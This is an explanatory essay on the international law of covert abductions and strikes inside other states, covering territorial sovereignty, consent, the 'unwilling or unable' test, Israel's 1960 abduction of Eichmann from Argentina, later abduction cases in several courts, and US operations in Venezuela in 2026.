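# Covert seizures and strikes on sheltered targets without the host state's consent

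## When one state may act inside another

Governments sometimes send agents, soldiers or aircraft to capture or kill a wanted person in a foreign country instead of asking that country to hand the person over. Israeli agents took Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, out of Argentina in 1960. American commandos killed Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, in Pakistan in 2011, and an American drone killed his successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul in 2022. In September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Qatar to try to kill leaders of the Palestinian armed group Hamas, who survived. These operations were covert in that the attackers hid them from the host state, the country where the target was living, until they were over. Each set off a dispute about the host's sovereignty. Each also raises the practical question of whether removing one person does lasting damage to an organisation,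 and the answer changes if the target is an AI system that can exist as many copies.

The disputes turn on a small number of legal rules, most of them older than the cases.

### Territorial sovereignty

Territorial sovereignty is a state's exclusive right to exercise public power on its own territory, including the power to arrest people and to use force. The classic statement of the rule comes from the Lotus case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926 the Lotus, a French mail steamer, collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman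 for something he had done aboard a French ship, but the Permanent Court ruled for Turkey.

In reaching that result, they drew a distinction that lawyers still use. A state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or an established custom permits it. But within its own borders, it has wide freedom to try people for things done abroad. A prosecutor can therefore charge someone who lives in another country and obtain a warrant, but the police who make the arrest must belong to that country or have its permission.

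### The ban on force, and two ways round it

When a state uses soldiers or missiles inside another, Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter also becomes relevant. It bars member states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Lawyers disagree about whether this ban always covers a brief strike on a private person by a state that does not seek the host's territory. In *Once Again*, an essay on American drone strikes in Afghanistan, the German law professor and judge Kai Ambos argues that a strike without the host's consent breaches the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs and could also breach Article 2(4). Whether or not it breaches Article 2(4), the host has a grievance unless the attacker can point to the host's consent, the authority of the Security Council, or self-defence.

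The UN Security Council can authorise force when it finds a threat to international peace, as it did for Libya in March 2011. This route is of little use for a manhunt, because the debate would warn the target and any of the five permanent members could veto the resolution. Governments have instead relied on the Council's general resolutions about terrorism. The Council adopted one of these, Resolution 1373, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which al-Qaeda had planned under Taliban shelter. Ambos thinks the resolution gave the United States good reason to claim self-defence at that time. He also points out that it requires states to bring terrorists to justice, which he takes to mean a trial.

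Consent is much more common. In *Unwilling or Unable* (2012), the American lawyer Ashley Deeks recommends express permission from a head of state or an official of similar rank, and leaves open whether silence or conduct could ever be enough. The two governments are not obliged to publish their agreement. Deeks warns against underestimating how often states cooperate in this way, since a host that agreed has no complaint to make and may have its own reasons for keeping quiet. The United States, for example, has carried out strikes on targets that Pakistan selected, which Just Security's *The Law of Consent-Based Interventions* calls "goodwill" strikes.

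When a host state consents quietly, outsiders cannot verify the consent and the host can later deny it. When President Wilson sent troops into Mexico in 1916 to catch Pancho Villa, his administration referred to an agreement with General Carranza's government. Carranza later disputed that any such agreement existed and denounced the incursion.

Even open and undisputed consent has limits. It excuses nothing if it was coerced, and a host cannot grant a power that it lacks. If the host's own police could not lawfully shoot a suspect on sight, the host cannot authorise an ally's air force to do so. Crootof (2016) argues in *Consent is Not Enough* that the visiting state may not treat permission as unlimited, and that both governments must determine for themselves which body of law governs the operation.

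### The killing of Tren de Aragua's leader, June 2026

A recent case tests both limits. Héctor Guerrero Flores, known as Niño Guerrero, led Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that operates across borders. American prosecutors had charged him with directing acts of terrorism and violence in the United States. On 12 June 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had killed him. According to MercoPress' *Trump says a US strike killed Niño Guerrero* (2026), he died in Bolívar state, in south-eastern Venezuela, and the Venezuelan government confirmed his death within hours.

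There is little doubt that Venezuela agreed to the operation in some form. According to Just Security's *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela*, Trump spoke of close coordination with "our friends in Venezuela", the American commander thanked Venezuelan security forces for their support in a "joint operation", and Caracas called it a combined operation and praised the exchange of intelligence. But accounts of what happened differ. ABC News' *US strike against Tren de Aragua leader in Venezuela exemplifies Trump's approach* (2026) describes an airstrike by the US military, whereas Martinez and Ward's *US strike kills leader of Venezuela's Tren de Aragua gang* (2026) reports that the Venezuelan information ministry spoke of clashes with criminal groups in which the leader was "neutralized". In the days after the strike, neither government explained who had given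 permission, when, or on what terms.

Whether Venezuela was free to refuse is much less clear. On 2 and 3 January American forces had entered the country and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Just Security's *War Powers, Venezuela, Drug Boats, and Congress* treats the incursion as part of continuing hostilities. Most of the government stayed in place, and Trump said repeatedly that the United States was in charge. The lawyers writing in Just Security accept that the public statements point to active collaboration, but they still see coercion as a large question, with good reason, because a government is badly placed to refuse a foreign army that has just captured its leader.

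### Self-defence and the "unwilling or unable" test

If the host has not consented and the Council has not authorised the action, the only remaining legal basis is self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves a state's inherent right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures, and requires the state to report its actions to the Council. The force must also be necessary and proportionate, and retaliation and general deterrence do not qualify as self-defence.

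The drafters of the UN Charter were thinking mainly of wars between states. When a group like al-Qaeda attacks, the country sheltering it may have had no part in the attack, yet any strike on the group there lands on that country's soil. The International Court of Justice has tended to ask whether the attack was in substance the host state's own. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the Court held that supplying rebels with weapons and logistical support was not an armed attack by the supplier. On that approach, a state can shelter or even equip a violent group without exposing its territory to lawful force in self-defence.

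Governments that strike anyway often rely on the "unwilling or unable" test. As Deeks describes it, the test applies when a non-state group carries out an armed attack from abroad and the victim state concludes that it needs force to stop further attacks. Before using force, the victim state must find out whether the host state is willing and able to deal with the group. If it is, the victim state must leave the job to the host. If not, the victim state may enter without consent and use as much force as the threat requires.

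Put like that, the test gives very little guidance, as Deeks herself complains. She went through some two centuries of incidents and drew from them six factors for a government to work through:

1. Consent and cooperation come first. The victim state should seek permission or propose a joint operation before it considers acting alone.
2. It should weigh the threat: how widely and intensely the group operates, how senior the members on the host's territory are, and how soon they are likely to attack again.
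3. It should ask the host to act, by arresting or expelling the group's members or by using force against them, and allow a reasonable time for an answer. Deeks makes an exception where the request itself would undercut the victim state's defence, above all where it has very strong reasons to think the host is colluding with the group and would warn it.
4. It should make a fair assessment of the host's control over the area and the strength of its forces. Turkey argued in 1996, for instance, that Iraq had lost authority over its own north.
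5. It should consider the means by which the host proposes to suppress the threat.
6. It should take account of its earlier dealings with the host.

When a state is pursuing a single fugitive, the outcome of the test depends almost entirely on the exception in the third factor. The pursuing state almost always fears a leak, since one phone call could prompt the fugitive to flee. If that fear were sufficient, the host would almost never get the chance to show that it was willing. Deeks's wording is stricter than that, but the state that wants to strike itself decides whether the exception applies.

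### Who accepts the test

The United States is the test's most prominent supporter. In September 2014 it told the Security Council that it was bombing the Islamic State group in Syria because the Syrian government "cannot and will not" confront the group effectively. Corten (2016), in *The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Test*, counted fifteen states in the coalition bombing Syria, but only the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey had explicitly invoked the test at the UN. Germany had done so by implication. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, also counts letters from Belgium and Norway as explicit or implicit uses. Britain's letters to the Council did not mention the test, although a British official later relied on it at a panel discussion reported by Just Security. Israel had earlier made the same kind of argument about Lebanon, and Russia about Georgia. Deeks, who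 supports the test, says in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* that the number of states supporting it is growing.

Mexico leads the opposition to the doctrine. In February 2021 it convened an informal meeting of Council members on the subject. The record that Mexico (2021) sent to the UN includes its own statement flatly rejecting the doctrine, on the grounds that Article 51 has no such clause and that the drafters made the article narrow on purpose. Tsagourias cites statements from Brazil, China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam at the same meeting as further evidence that the doctrine's status is unsettled. A day after the meeting, the United States bombed Iraqi militias in Syria without Syria's consent, according to Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021).

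Supporters argue that Article 51 does not specify who must carry out an armed attack, and that necessity makes it unreasonable to expect a country under attack to wait until it can prove a government was responsible. Tsagourias cites the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, which on his analysis could not be attributed to any state under the usual rules. If self-defence depended on attribution, he says, Israel would have had no right to defend itself.

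Corten replies with the example of Syria. Its government was itself fighting the Islamic State and asking other countries for help, so nobody could fairly call it a willing shelter. Washington never asked for its consent, although Deeks puts consent first among her factors. The American case therefore rested only on the fact that Syria had not yet won. If that is enough, any state with a stubborn insurgency loses the protection of Article 2(4) whenever a stronger state feels threatened by the insurgents. Corten also doubts that all the supporters believed their own argument. Canada's foreign minister told parliament in October 2014 that there was no legal basis for strikes in Syria, and five months later Canada adopted the American position without any new authorisation.

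His doubt is based on how international custom forms. States must follow a practice in the belief that the law permits or requires it. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015) quotes Deeks's admission that she found no cases in which states clearly said they were following the test out of legal obligation. She also concedes that factors drawn mostly from intervening states' explanations will favour those states. *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2015), on the same law blog, objects to building a rule on the conduct of a few powerful countries while ignoring the views of the Global South.

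The critics have the better case about current law. The supporters' worry about undefended victims is still serious, whether or not one accepts the "unwilling or unable" test. Tsagourias shares that worry but finds the test inadequate, because there is no agreement on what "unwilling" or "unable" means or what evidence would prove either. He would let a state defend itself against whoever attacked it and would excuse the incidental breach of the host's sovereignty. This approach is simpler, but it would place an even greater burden on the host.

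States still disagree over the test. Just Security's *An Insider’s View of the Life Cycle of Self-Defense Reports* counts at least thirteen states that have reported force of this kind to the Council since 2014. Mexico argued in a 2025 position paper that other states' silence about such reports is not acceptance, because the Council's opaque procedure gives them little real chance to respond. In Latin America in 2026, the United States appears to have relied on consent instead. Just Security's *A Dangerous Legal Loophole* lists joint operations with Ecuador from March, in which a strike on a supposed drug camp hit a dairy farm. It also lists a partnership with Guatemala in May, after which Guatemala's government denied having allowed strikes, and cites reports that the Defense Department meant to press Honduras and Mexico for permission. Relying on this kind of consent avoids the dispute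 over the test but leads to disputes over whether the consent was real.

### Three questions that people often run together

The legality of a raid involves at least three separate questions, though people tend to argue as if there were only one. A government can be in the right on one question and in the wrong on another.

Whether the host state was wronged depends on whether it consented, whether the Security Council authorised the action, and whether the action was lawful self-defence. The complaint belongs to the host state, which can pursue it or drop it. In the Guerrero case, Venezuela has no complaint unless someone coerced it.

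The host state's consent has little bearing on whether the attackers may lawfully kill the target. In an armed conflict between a state and an organised armed group, soldiers may attack the group's fighters and commanders because of their role, even when they pose no immediate danger. Such a conflict exists only if the group is organised for military violence and the fighting is intense and prolonged. Even then, Ambos notes, lawyers dispute whether every member is a target or only the leaders and fighters. Outside armed conflict, the rules for police apply, and officers may kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. The Trump administration says that it is at war with Tren de Aragua. Lawyers writing in Just Security find no evidence that either condition for an armed conflict is met, and add that neither an indictment nor a "terrorist" label authorises killing. If they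 are right, the strike was unlawful even if Venezuela freely agreed to it. A state can also violate another country's sovereignty by entering it to kill an enemy commander whom the laws of war allow it to attack.

**May a court try an abducted defendant?** The Lotus judges left states free to try people for acts committed abroad, but they had no reason to consider how the accused came to be in court, because Lieutenant Demons had gone ashore at the Turkish authorities' request. Courts in several countries have gone further and tried defendants whom their governments had abducted, under the doctrine of *male captus, bene detentus* ("wrongly captured, properly detained"). The most famous example is Israel's trial of Adolf Eichmann.

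## The abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Argentina, 1960

Adolf Eichmann was the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews from across occupied Europe to ghettos and death camps. He escaped from American custody after the war, lived under a false name in northern Germany for some years, and entered Argentina in 1950 on a Red Cross passport as Ricardo Klement. By 1960 he worked at a Mercedes-Benz plant near Buenos Aires and lived with his wife and sons in a small brick house at the edge of the city. His eldest son still used the surname Eichmann, which revealed the family's identity.

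### How Israel found him

The first useful tip came from Lothar Hermann, a nearly blind German émigré of Jewish descent whose daughter had dated Eichmann's son Klaus. In 1957 Hermann wrote to Fritz Bauer, the attorney general of the West German state of Hesse. Bauer, a Jew whom the Nazis had imprisoned in 1933, did not trust West German officials to keep the tip secret, so he passed it to Israel.

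Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, gave the tip little weight. An agent who inspected the address early in 1958 saw a shabby house in a poor street and could not believe that a senior Nazi lived there. Hermann then confused matters by wrongly concluding that the landlord was Eichmann. Isser Harel, the head of Mossad, let the matter drop. In December 1959 Bauer came to Jerusalem and reported Eichmann's alias, "Klement", which he had learned from another informant. German journalists identified this informant in 2021 as Gerhard Klammer, a geologist who had worked with Eichmann in Argentina. Hermann had reported the same name, which was on an electricity meter at the house, almost two years before Bauer's visit.

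The participants' memoirs disagree about why this time was lost. Harel, in *The House on Garibaldi Street* (1975), presents Hermann as an unreliable witness whose story his men had tested fairly. Zvi Aharoni, the interrogator who eventually traced Eichmann, argues in *Operation Eichmann* that Harel's service bungled a good lead, and the evidence of the meter supports him.

Aharoni flew to Buenos Aires in early March 1960 and found that the family had just moved. He sent a messenger to the old address with a birthday present for Klaus, learned where one of the sons worked, and traced the family to Garibaldi Street in the suburb of San Fernando. Eichmann's wife owned the plot there under her maiden name. Aharoni photographed the man of the house with a camera hidden in a briefcase, and Harel began to assemble a team.

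### Why Israel did not ask for extradition

Argentina and Israel had no extradition treaty in force, and a request would have gone through many officials before police arrested Eichmann, who had already changed his name and moved countries once. Other Nazis also lived in Argentina, including Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor who experimented on prisoners. West Germany had been trying to get custody of Mengele since 1959, without success.

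According to the Israel State Archives' *Behind the scenes at the Eichmann Trial*, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion gave Harel permission for the abduction because he thought moral and historical considerations outweighed everything else, including the diplomatic risk of violating a friendly country's sovereignty. After the abduction became public, Israel's Foreign Ministry considered using Mengele's presence in Argentina to show that the Argentine government would never have handed Eichmann over.

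Israel reasonably guessed that Eichmann would be warned if it asked Argentina to arrest him, but it never tested that guess. Argentina replied at the time that if Israel knew where Eichmann was, it could have used legitimate means to have the local authorities arrest him. It is not known whether the Argentine police would have reached him before he was warned.

### The seizure, the safe house and the flight

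On the evening of 11 May 1960 the Israelis waited with two cars near Garibaldi Street for the bus that usually brought Eichmann home from work. He was not on it, but they stayed, and he got off a later bus shortly after eight. Peter Malkin, a Mossad agent, stopped him with a few words of Spanish and grabbed him. The two men fell into a ditch before the others pulled Eichmann into a car. Under questioning that night, Eichmann gave two false names before his own.

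The team then had to hide Eichmann for nine days because the El Al airliner that was to fly him out was not due until 19 May. The plane was bringing an Israeli delegation to the celebrations of Argentina's 150th anniversary. The agents kept him in a rented house, shackled to a bed and wearing opaque goggles.

During those days Eichmann, a prisoner with no way of leaving, signed a statement saying he was ready to stand trial in Israel. He wrote that it was futile to keep evading justice, that nobody had threatened him or promised him anything, and that he wanted legal aid and access to documents. "I wish at last to achieve inner peace," he added. In *Eichmann in My Hands* (1990), Malkin says he obtained the signature himself, over nights of forbidden conversation in which he gave Eichmann wine and cigarettes. Aharoni says he obtained it during the interrogation and that Malkin invented the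 conversations.

Harel hoped to put Mengele on the same plane as Eichmann, but accounts again conflict, this time over whether agents found him. According to Harel, they watched an address where Mengele had lived and found that he had left. Rafi Eitan, who led the team on the ground, said decades later that his men had located Mengele, but that he, Eitan, had refused to attempt a second kidnapping for fear of losing Eichmann. Mengele had taken Paraguayan citizenship in late 1959, which fits Harel's account better, though he may have returned to Argentina to visit. He died in Brazil in 1979, having never stood trial.

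On the night of 20 May a doctor sedated Eichmann, and the agents dressed him in an El Al uniform and walked him onto the plane, passing him off as a sick crew member. The plane left just after midnight, refuelled in Dakar and landed in Israel on 22 May. The next day Ben-Gurion told his cabinet and then the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that Israel was holding Eichmann. According to the Israel State Archives, he would not name the country of capture even when a minister asked him directly. In the cabinet discussion quoted in The Times of Israel's *From the archives*, Harel told the ministers that Eichmann had expected beatings and did not understand why none came.

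### The "volunteers"

Within days newspapers had named Argentina as the site of the abduction, and the Argentine government asked Israel for an explanation. Israel answered in a diplomatic note of 3 June. *Letter dated 21 June 1960 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Comay, 1960) reproduced the full text of the note for the Security Council.

According to Israel, Jewish volunteers, some of them Israelis, had hunted Eichmann for fifteen years. One group traced him to Argentina and asked him whether he would stand trial in Israel. He asked for twenty-four hours to think it over, and the next day he agreed and gave them a handwritten letter. The volunteers removed him "with his full consent" and delivered him to Israel's security services, which told the government on 23 May that they had him. Israel said its government did not learn that he had come from Argentina until 2 June. It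 expressed regret if the volunteers had broken Argentine law or interfered with Argentina's sovereignty.

The note's central claim was false, since Ben-Gurion had authorised the operation, and the note gave readers reason to doubt it. Eichmann's letter, which Israel reproduced in full, ends with the words "Buenos Aires, May 1960". Ben-Gurion had told his ministers about such a letter on 23 May. It is hard to see how a government that had the letter could have gone another ten days without knowing where Eichmann had been.

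The claim that volunteers had seized Eichmann was still useful to Israel, because the rule against arrests abroad makes a state responsible for its own agents, while a private kidnapping is primarily a matter for the local police. Israel could therefore keep him and apologise for the wrong done to Argentina without admitting responsibility.

Ben-Gurion instead made a moral argument in a personal letter to President Arturo Frondizi on 7 June, though he repeated the story of the volunteers and of Eichmann's consent. He said he did not underestimate the "formal violation of Argentine law", but asked Frondizi not to judge it from "a purely formal angle". He wrote that hundreds of people in Israel and elsewhere had known no peace since the war until somebody found Eichmann. They wanted him to answer to the Jewish people in court, and Ben-Gurion insisted that only Israel could hold that trial.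 He also appealed to Frondizi as someone who had himself fought a dictatorship.

### Argentina's answer

Argentina replied to the note on 8 June. Its chargé d'affaires at the UN forwarded the text two days later in *Letter dated 10 June 1960 from the Representative of Argentina* (Quijano, 1960), which is still the best short statement of the host state's case.

Argentina began by condemning the Nazis' crimes and saying it understood the feelings of the Jewish people. It then invoked its territorial sovereignty and argued that no part of a state's authority is more exclusive than its power to coerce people.

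The Argentine lawyers could establish Israel's responsibility without disproving its claim that volunteers had seized Eichmann. Israel was responsible if the men were its agents, and it was still responsible if they had acted entirely on their own, because it had publicly congratulated them and kept Eichmann. The International Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way in 1980 about the American hostages in Tehran, holding that Iran's approval of the embassy's occupation, and its decision to prolong it, had turned the militants' conduct into an act of the Iranian state.

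Argentina was sceptical that Eichmann had consented and said that the evidence was "open to several interpretations". It could have objected more strongly, because his consent was irrelevant. Israel had infringed Argentina's right, which a resident cannot waive on the state's behalf.

Argentina also objected to a trial in Israel, because Article VI of the Genocide Convention, which Israel had ratified, provides for trial in the country where the crime took place or before an international tribunal. It demanded that Israel return Eichmann within the week and punish his abductors. Israel would then be free to request him through the proper procedure.

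Israel sent no reply in that time. Argentina recalled its ambassador on 12 June, and Frondizi said the ambassador would not go back without "ample reparation", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Frondizi Reiterates Demand for Eichmann's Return to Argentina*. On 15 June Argentina took the dispute to the Security Council. Its representative, Amadeo, argued that the importance of trying Eichmann could not limit a sovereign right, because accepting such a limit would mean approving of states taking the law into their own hands (*Letter dated 15 June 1960 from the Representative of Argentina*, UN document S/4336).

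Israel tried to keep the matter out of the UN Security Council. In the Council's *Letter dated 21 June 1960 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1960), which is separate from the letter that carried the note of 3 June, Israel argued that the Council could examine only disputes whose continuation was likely to endanger peace. In Israel's view, Argentina's complaint of a dangerous precedent did not meet that test. Israel added that Ben-Gurion and Frondizi were due to meet in Europe that week and could settle the matter themselves. The Council took up the complaint the next day.

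### The debate of 22 and 23 June

Golda Meir, Israel's foreign minister, spoke on the first day and apologised on her government's behalf for any breach of Argentine law. She asked the Council to consider that breach in light of Eichmann's crimes and the people who had suffered them. She also asked whether the threat to peace lay in bringing him to trial before the survivors or in leaving him free and unpunished. Her moral case was strong, and no member of the Council disputed what Eichmann had done.

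Sir Claude Corea of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) gave the most direct reply when he opened the UN Security Council's last meeting on the subject on 23 June. He praised Argentina for putting its case with moderation and force, and said that if the Council accepted Israel's case, any state could plead its "vital interests" to excuse entering another. Ceylon had been independent for only twelve years, and a small country has more to fear from such a rule than a large one.

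Corea's objection holds even if Meir was sincere and Eichmann was guilty. Meir wanted the Council to treat the case as unique, which was a fair description of the Holocaust. But an exception for unique cases is of little use as a legal rule, because each government would decide for itself which of its enemies qualified, as later governments have done in several cases.

At the UN Security Council's *867th Meeting* (1960), the Polish delegate Bohdan Lewandowski said that nothing could justify a breach of sovereignty, but that the quarrel must not end up benefiting Eichmann and other war criminals in hiding. He argued that there would have been no dispute if certain states had not sheltered such people. He spent most of his speech attacking West Germany, where, he said, 1,500 judges from Hitler's time still sat on the bench.

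### Resolution 138

Argentina's draft resolution was milder than its earlier demands. It asked Israel for "appropriate reparation" and did not mention returning Eichmann. The United States then proposed two changes, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Amendments to the draft resolution of Argentina* (1960). One added a reference to the worldwide concern that Eichmann "should be brought to appropriate justice", and the other added a hope that Argentina and Israel would restore their friendly relations.

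The Council adopted the amended text as Resolution 138 on 23 June. Eight members voted for it and none against. Poland and the Soviet Union abstained, and Argentina, which had a seat on the Council that year, took no part in the vote. The UN Security Council's *Question relating to the case of Adolf Eichmann* (1960) contains three operative paragraphs:

1. The Council declared that acts of this kind, which affect a state's sovereignty and so cause friction, may endanger international peace and security if repeated.
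2. It requested Israel to make appropriate reparation in accordance with the UN Charter and international law.
3. It hoped for better relations between the two countries.

The Security Council's resolution condemns only the Nazi persecution of the Jews, though writers often call it a condemnation of Israel, as do the Israel State Archives. The Council upheld the principle on which Argentina relied and directed its warning at states that might carry out similar abductions in future.

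### Why "appropriate reparation" did not mean sending Eichmann back

Argentina had good grounds under ordinary legal principles for wanting Eichmann back. In the Chorzów Factory case of 1928, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation should, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of the wrong and restore the earlier situation. For a kidnapping, that would normally mean releasing the victim or returning him.

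Meir saw the danger and asked the Council before the vote what the phrase meant. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador, called the question thoroughly reasonable and gave his government's answer at the start of the next meeting. In its view, the Council's statement of its views in the resolution, together with the apology Meir had already made, would complete the reparation and close the incident.

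This was one member's interpretation and did not bind the others, but none of them seriously contested it. Two members abstained for fear that a vote in favour might look like an order to return Eichmann, according to JTA's *Security Council Rejects Demand for Return of Eichmann to Argentina*. China, Ecuador, Tunisia, Italy and Ceylon voted in favour without calling for his return. The Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, pressed Mario Amadeo of Argentina on whether "reparation" included returning Eichmann. Amadeo refused to give a yes or no, although he had demanded Eichmann's return in the Council the day before.

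The headline on that report is slightly overstated, because the Council never voted on Eichmann's return, which Argentina had left out of the draft resolution. The vague wording suited nearly everyone. Argentina could tell its public that the Council had ordered reparation, Israel could keep Eichmann, and governments that did not want to rescue him could still vote to uphold sovereignty.

The dispute continued into July, when Argentina expelled the Israeli ambassador. Officials of both countries then worked out a joint statement with Shabtai Rosenne, the Israeli Foreign Ministry's legal adviser, and the two governments issued it on 3 August 1960. They said they regarded the incident as settled and that it had arisen from the action of "citizens of Israel", which had "violated the basic rights of the State of Argentina". The statement acknowledged the violation without attributing it to the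 Israeli government, and neither side mentioned returning Eichmann.

Relations between Argentina and Israel returned to normal within months. Argentina's Jews suffered more from the abduction than either government did. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, records accusations of divided loyalty and outbreaks of antisemitic violence against them.

### How the Israeli courts answered the abduction argument

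Eichmann's trial opened in Jerusalem on 11 April 1961. His lawyer, Robert Servatius, objected to the court's jurisdiction on two grounds. He argued that an Israeli court could not try a man whom Israel had kidnapped, and that Israel had no power to punish crimes committed abroad before the state existed. In paragraphs 8 and 9 of the District Court of Jerusalem's *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, the judges separated the two objections, pointing out that the second would have been equally strong if Eichmann had come to Israel voluntarily, as a tourist under an assumed name.

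The trial judges answered the abduction argument in paragraphs 41 to 52 of their judgment. The Supreme Court summarised and endorsed those passages in paragraph 13 of its appeal judgment of 29 May 1962, which is in the Israel Ministry of Justice's *The Trial of Adolf Eichmann*. The trial judges began with a long line of British, American and continental cases in which courts had declined to ask how a defendant came before them, a doctrine known as *male captus, bene detentus*. They held that it applies even if the kidnappers were agents of the prosecuting state, because the abduction violates the host state's right, not the prisoner's. The host state may take the matter up with the other government, but it is not for the criminal court to decide.

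A state can waive a right that belongs to it, and Argentina had done so in the communiqué of 3 August, before the prosecution presented its indictment. In the judges' view, this had remedied any breach of international law. The right to grant asylum also belonged to Argentina alone, and it could hardly have granted asylum to a man it knew under a false name. The judges recognised one exception, that a state receiving someone extradited for one offence may not try him for another. This could not help Eichmann, because Argentina had never extradited him.

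The details of the kidnapping therefore did not matter, and both courts refused to hear evidence that the Israeli government was behind it. This spared the government some embarrassment, because it had told Argentina that volunteers were responsible. But the refusal was consistent with the doctrine, since there was no reason to call witnesses to prove government involvement if it made no difference in law.

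Servatius put four further points to the Supreme Court:

- The older cases concerned offenders who had fled from a court that already had the power to try them, whereas Eichmann had never fled from Israel, which did not exist when he committed his crimes. The judges answered that he was a fugitive from the law of nations. Crimes against humanity are the concern of every state, so any state that holds the offender may try him, and Israel acquired that power when it came into being in 1948.
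- The Security Council had asked Israel for reparation, which implied a breach that the court ought to investigate. The judges replied that the Council was settling a dispute between two states. It knew that Israel was holding Eichmann for trial and had given no hint of an objection.
- The communiqué was meant only to end diplomatic friction and did not waive Argentina's claims. Servatius wanted to question both countries' ministers of justice about this. The court found the wording clear and declined to call them.
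- The kidnapping had violated Eichmann's own right to liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court observed that Israel was not a party to the Convention, and that it had already explained why abduction did not remove its jurisdiction.

The last of these answers is the weakest. The judges had held that Eichmann could be guilty of an international crime because international law imposes duties directly on individuals. Servatius asked why it should not also give individuals rights, and the court gave no real answer. Courts that have since turned away from *male captus* have mostly done so because of what happened to the defendant or how the prosecuting state behaved, and have given less weight to the host state's complaint.

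The Supreme Court had a stronger legal argument for Israel's power to try the case. It relied on the Lotus judgment to hold that states are free to try people for acts committed abroad. Argentina had invoked an article of the Genocide Convention, but the court read that article as imposing a duty concerning future crimes and leaving intact the older power of every state to punish such offences. The judges also cited the practical considerations that West Germany had refused Servatius's request to seek Eichmann's extradition, that no other country had protested against the trial, and that most of the witnesses and many documents were in Israel. Israel hanged Eichmann on the night of 31 May 1962, two days after the judgment.

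### American courts go further

American courts had been trying abducted defendants since the nineteenth century. The US government had sent a messenger to Peru with extradition papers for Frederick Ker, whom Illinois wanted for larceny. The messenger never presented the papers, but seized Ker by force and put him on a ship. In Ker v. Illinois (1886), the Supreme Court ruled that this did not deprive Ker of due process and that Illinois could try him. Peru could still complain, and Ker could sue his kidnapper.

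Frisbie v. Collins (1952) extended the rule to kidnapping by the police. Shirley Collins claimed Michigan officers had seized him in Chicago, handcuffed and beaten him, and driven him to Michigan. The Court held that due process requires a fair trial on proper charges, and that nothing in the Constitution obliges a court to let a guilty man go because he was brought there against his will. The case involved no foreign country, so it offers little guidance on sovereignty.

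United States v. Alvarez-Machain (1992) arose from a similar abduction. American prosecutors accused Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor, of helping a drug cartel torture an agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration by keeping the agent alive for further questioning. In 1990 men acting for the agency abducted the doctor from his office in Guadalajara and flew him to Texas. Mexico protested and demanded his return. Two lower courts ruled that the kidnapping had violated the extradition treaty between the two countries and ordered the US government to send him home.

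The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the treaty set out a procedure for extradition but did not expressly forbid other ways of obtaining a suspect. He wrote that the abduction might well have been "shocking" and a breach of general international law, but that this was for the President to resolve with Mexico. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought it absurd that two countries would negotiate detailed limits on extradition while leaving each other free to ignore them and kidnap suspects. A trial judge acquitted the doctor later that year for lack of evidence.

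Stevens had the better argument about the treaty. The ruling also goes further than the Eichmann judgments. The judges in Jerusalem gave weight to the fact that Argentina had settled its claim, whereas Mexico was still demanding its citizen's return while the American courts heard the case.

### Courts that refused

Two judgments from the same period reached the opposite conclusion. In December 1986, men acting for South Africa abducted Ebrahim Ismail Ebrahim from Swaziland. He was a member of the African National Congress, which the South African government had fought for decades. A South African court convicted him of treason and sentenced him to twenty years. In State v. Ebrahim (1991), the country's highest court set the conviction aside because the trial court had never had jurisdiction over him, and he was freed. The court relied on Roman-Dutch common law, South Africa's inherited legal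 system, and reasoned that a state which goes to court must come with "clean hands".

Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in 1993 in the case of Paul Bennett, a New Zealander whom the English police wanted for fraud and had traced to South Africa. Bennett alleged that instead of requesting his extradition, they had arranged with the South African police to put him on a plane to London. The Lords held that if this was true, the English courts could stop the prosecution as an abuse of process. They reasoned that judges should not lend their authority to a prosecution that the state had made possible by ignoring the law, even if the trial would be fair.

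Bennett's case shows the weakness in the Israeli reasoning. On his account, South Africa's own police had helped, so the host state had no grievance to waive. If the host's sovereignty were the only interest at stake, he would have had no defence. The Lords found another interest, the integrity of their own courts, which no foreign government can waive. The Court of Appeal applied the principle in 1999 to Nicholas Mullen, who was serving thirty years for conspiring to cause explosions. British officials had arranged his deportation from Zimbabwe in a way that denied him a lawyer and avoided extradition. The judges quashed his conviction although nobody suggested his trial had been unfair.

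Courts still follow both approaches, and the gravity of the charge probably influences which one they choose. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the case of Dragan Nikolić, a Bosnian Serb camp commander whom unknown men had kidnapped in Serbia and handed to NATO-led troops. Its appeals judges cited Eichmann's case among others and concluded that courts are reluctant to release people accused of genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes just because of how they were caught. They allowed an exception where the authorities had seriously mistreated the prisoner. That is a sensible compromise for international crimes, but it does little to justify kidnapping people for fraud or drug offences.

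### The seizure of Nicolás Maduro

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. He was Venezuela's head of state, living in the capital he governed from, rather than a fugitive sheltered by another country. The Americans took him and his wife, Cilia Flores, to New York, where prosecutors had charged him in 2020 with conspiring to traffic cocaine.

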